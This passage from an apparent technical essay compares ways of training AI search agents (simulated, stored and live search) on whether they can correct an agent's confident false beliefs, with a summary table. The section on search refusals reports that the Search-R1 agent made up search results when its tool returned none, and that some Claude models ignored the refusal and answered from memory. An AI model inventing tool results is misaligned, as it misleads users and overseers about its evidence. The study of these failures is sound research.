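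The larger sum works out at about 50 cents per thousand queries. Sun and colleagues paid about $9 per thousand, and at that price nine million queries would cost more than $80,000. Storage also cut the average time each attempt spent waiting for search results to 0.8 seconds, compared with 186 seconds on the live web. This let Ai2 allow up to 150 tool calls per attempt, where some earlier open agents had ten. An agent with that many calls can look for a second source when the first contains something unexpected.

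Ai2 observed no gap between performance in the stored environment and on the live web. DR Tulu 2 beat Tongyi DeepResearch, the best earlier open agent, by an average of 9.7 points over ten benchmarks. According to Techkoll, agents trained on the stored pages also did better on the real web than agents trained with live search. This transfer is less surprising than transfer from fictional worlds would be, because the agent had practised on the same kind of pages. The results are also averages, which can hide a small group of questions on which the agent is confidently wrong.

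A higher average score does not prove that an agent searches better. In Sun and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning raised accuracy even without a search tool. Measuring accuracy without search before and after training is therefore an important check on any search agent. If it rises as much as accuracy with search, the agent has mostly become better at answering from memory.

Real pages can contradict an agent's real beliefs. People wrote most of these pages without help from the agent or a simulator, so the first of the four claims doesn't apply and the second is much weaker. Pages collected in 2026 can also describe events after the agent's original training, which gives it practice with true sources that surprise it.

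An old document collection can train an agent to give up correct beliefs. Search-R1 uses a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is older than much of the text its agents had already learned from. If an office has a new holder since then, the agent may know the new officeholder while the page names the old one. If the answers in the question set are equally old, the agent is rewarded for replacing its correct answer with the outdated one. This would make it more willing to follow documents but also teach it to ignore their dates.

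Training on new pages doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to judge sources well either. DR-Anything builds its questions from the document collection, so an error on a page could end up in the grading criteria, and the agent would earn reward for repeating it. If nearly all the collected pages are accurate, the agent also gains little reward from learning which ones to doubt.

Stored collections also have gaps, and search tools usually hide them by returning the closest passages they have, even when none answers the question. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Selvendran (2026) tested a tool that returns a one-sentence refusal instead. The test used 557 questions and an index of 21 million passages, with and without the passages that answer the questions. With the refusal, two Qwen3 models declined to answer an average of 97% of the unanswerable questions, up from 23% without it. Claude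 Haiku 4.5 went from 28% to 57%.

Two larger Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly ignored the refusal and answered from memory. Search-R1, which had trained with a tool that always returned human-written text, ignored the refusal and made up search results. Training on a frozen corpus therefore doesn't by itself prevent a closed loop, because the agent can simulate results when the tool returns none. Developers could include refusals in training, with some reward for declining to answer, so that an agent learns what to do when a search fails.

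### Generated documents with supplied evidence

A developer who wants the flexibility of a simulator can put more than the final answer in its prompt. If the prompt for the Clara Novello question included a passage about her family, the simulator would no longer have to recall whether her father was Vincent or Alfred, and it could contradict an agent that had the wrong name. The first claim would then no longer apply to facts in the passage, and the simulator and agent would be unlikely to share errors about them.

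The Qwen team's experiments with software tools suggest that supplying facts helps. When its simulator imitated the tools without special instructions, training on it lowered an agent's score on the Tool Decathlon benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5, but raised its score on MCPMark, a set of 127 tasks, from 21.5 to 24.6. The team then gave the simulator a summary of the hidden state behind a real session, such as the contents of a database, with instructions on how to respond at each turn. The Tool Decathlon score rose to 36.1 and the MCPMark score to 33.8. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the earlier failure to insufficient grounding in the simulator.

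But the simulator also had instructions to inject errors and withhold some results, so the gain may have come partly from harder practice. Software tools also differ from search, because an agent is seldom confident about what a particular database contains.

Grounding also doesn't constrain details that the evidence doesn't cover. If a simulator has a passage about Vincent Novello that doesn't give his date of death, it may invent one. This may explain some of the errors in *DeepStress*'s supposedly true documents.

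For ordinary factual questions, a developer who already has the evidence may have little reason to rewrite it with a simulator, since the agent could read the original passage. A simulator is more useful for producing controlled variations, such as an outdated page or the same claim from sources of different quality. A developer could pair these with questions on which the agent has a confident false belief, to create sources that would surprise the agent and are rare in a random sample of the web.

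Finding such questions requires some measure of how much a document changes the agent's mind. Hou (2026), in *Dr. Free*, trains a model to write questions from chains of facts in a knowledge graph, each with matching passages. The question writer earns a reward only if

P(answer | question, all passages) > max P(answer | question, shortcut)

where the maximum covers several "shortcut" contexts that lack the full evidence. The method was designed to produce questions that really need more than one passage, and agents trained on them did better than earlier ones that trained without human-written data.

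The same comparison could also help find the agent's false beliefs if one of the contexts contained no passage. In that context, the probability of the correct answer would be low whenever the agent had a false belief or no belief. A developer could identify the false beliefs by also checking how often the agent gives one particular wrong answer, then train the agent on documents that correct them.

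### Combining simulated and real search

A simulator can also help an agent choose its searches without supplying the evidence. In *Seer* (2026), an agent proposes several possible tool calls, and a simulator based on Qwen3.5-9B predicts what each would return. The agent compares the predictions and picks one call. The software then runs that call, and only the real result enters the agent's history.

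This keeps the first claim from applying to evidence, because the agent never has to rely on a simulated document as a source. Errors that the agent and the simulator share could still affect which searches the agent runs. If both wrongly link the perfume Curious to Beyoncé, the predicted results for a search about Beyoncé's perfumes may look the most promising. The real results might expose the mistake, but the agent could also reject a better query because the simulator failed to predict what that query would find.

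Developers could also train with a simulator for most questions and live search for the rest. It is hard to say how much live search would be enough, but the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues allow a rough guess. In those experiments, learning to switch took roughly 35 groups of attempts with a successful switch.

A ZeroSearch run has 12,800 questions, so using live search for a tenth of them would cover 1,280. Suppose that on 3% of these, the agent holds a confident false belief and a real search returns the truth. The agent could then learn to change its mind on 38 questions. With five attempts per question and two searches per attempt, the live searches would cost about $13 at $1 per thousand, or $117 at the price Sun and colleagues paid.

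The number 35 comes from small models playing a game, and it counts only groups in which at least one attempt succeeds. An agent that always rejected the surprising page would learn nothing from the 38 questions. A developer could raise the number cheaply by using live search mainly for questions the agent confidently gets wrong. Despite these limits, the estimate suggests that an agent might get some practice at being corrected without giving up simulated search.

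The table below compares these environments with the ones from earlier sections. The last column concerns beliefs about the real world.

| Environment | Origin of the facts | Can it contradict a confident false belief with the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| *SSRL*, own results | The agent's weights | Rarely, when the agent's answers vary |
| ZeroSearch | The reference answer, with the rest from the simulator's weights | Usually on the final answer, and elsewhere only if the simulator doesn't share the error |
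| *Qwen-AgentWorld*, fictional worlds | Databases of invented facts, with details from the simulator | No, because the agent has no belief about the invented facts |
| SearchGym | An invented knowledge graph | No, for the same reason |
| Generated documents with evidence | The supplied evidence, with the rest from the simulator's weights | Yes, on points that the evidence covers |
| Search-R1 | Wikipedia as of 2018 | Yes, but not about later events |
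| DR Tulu 2 | Web pages collected before training | Yes, if the collection contains the right page |
| *Seer* | Real search results, with a simulator to help choose searches | Yes, if the agent picks a search that finds the right page |
| Simulated and live search combined | The simulator for some questions and the web for others | Yes, on the questions that use live search |
| Live search | Current web pages | Yes, if the agent finds and opens the right page |
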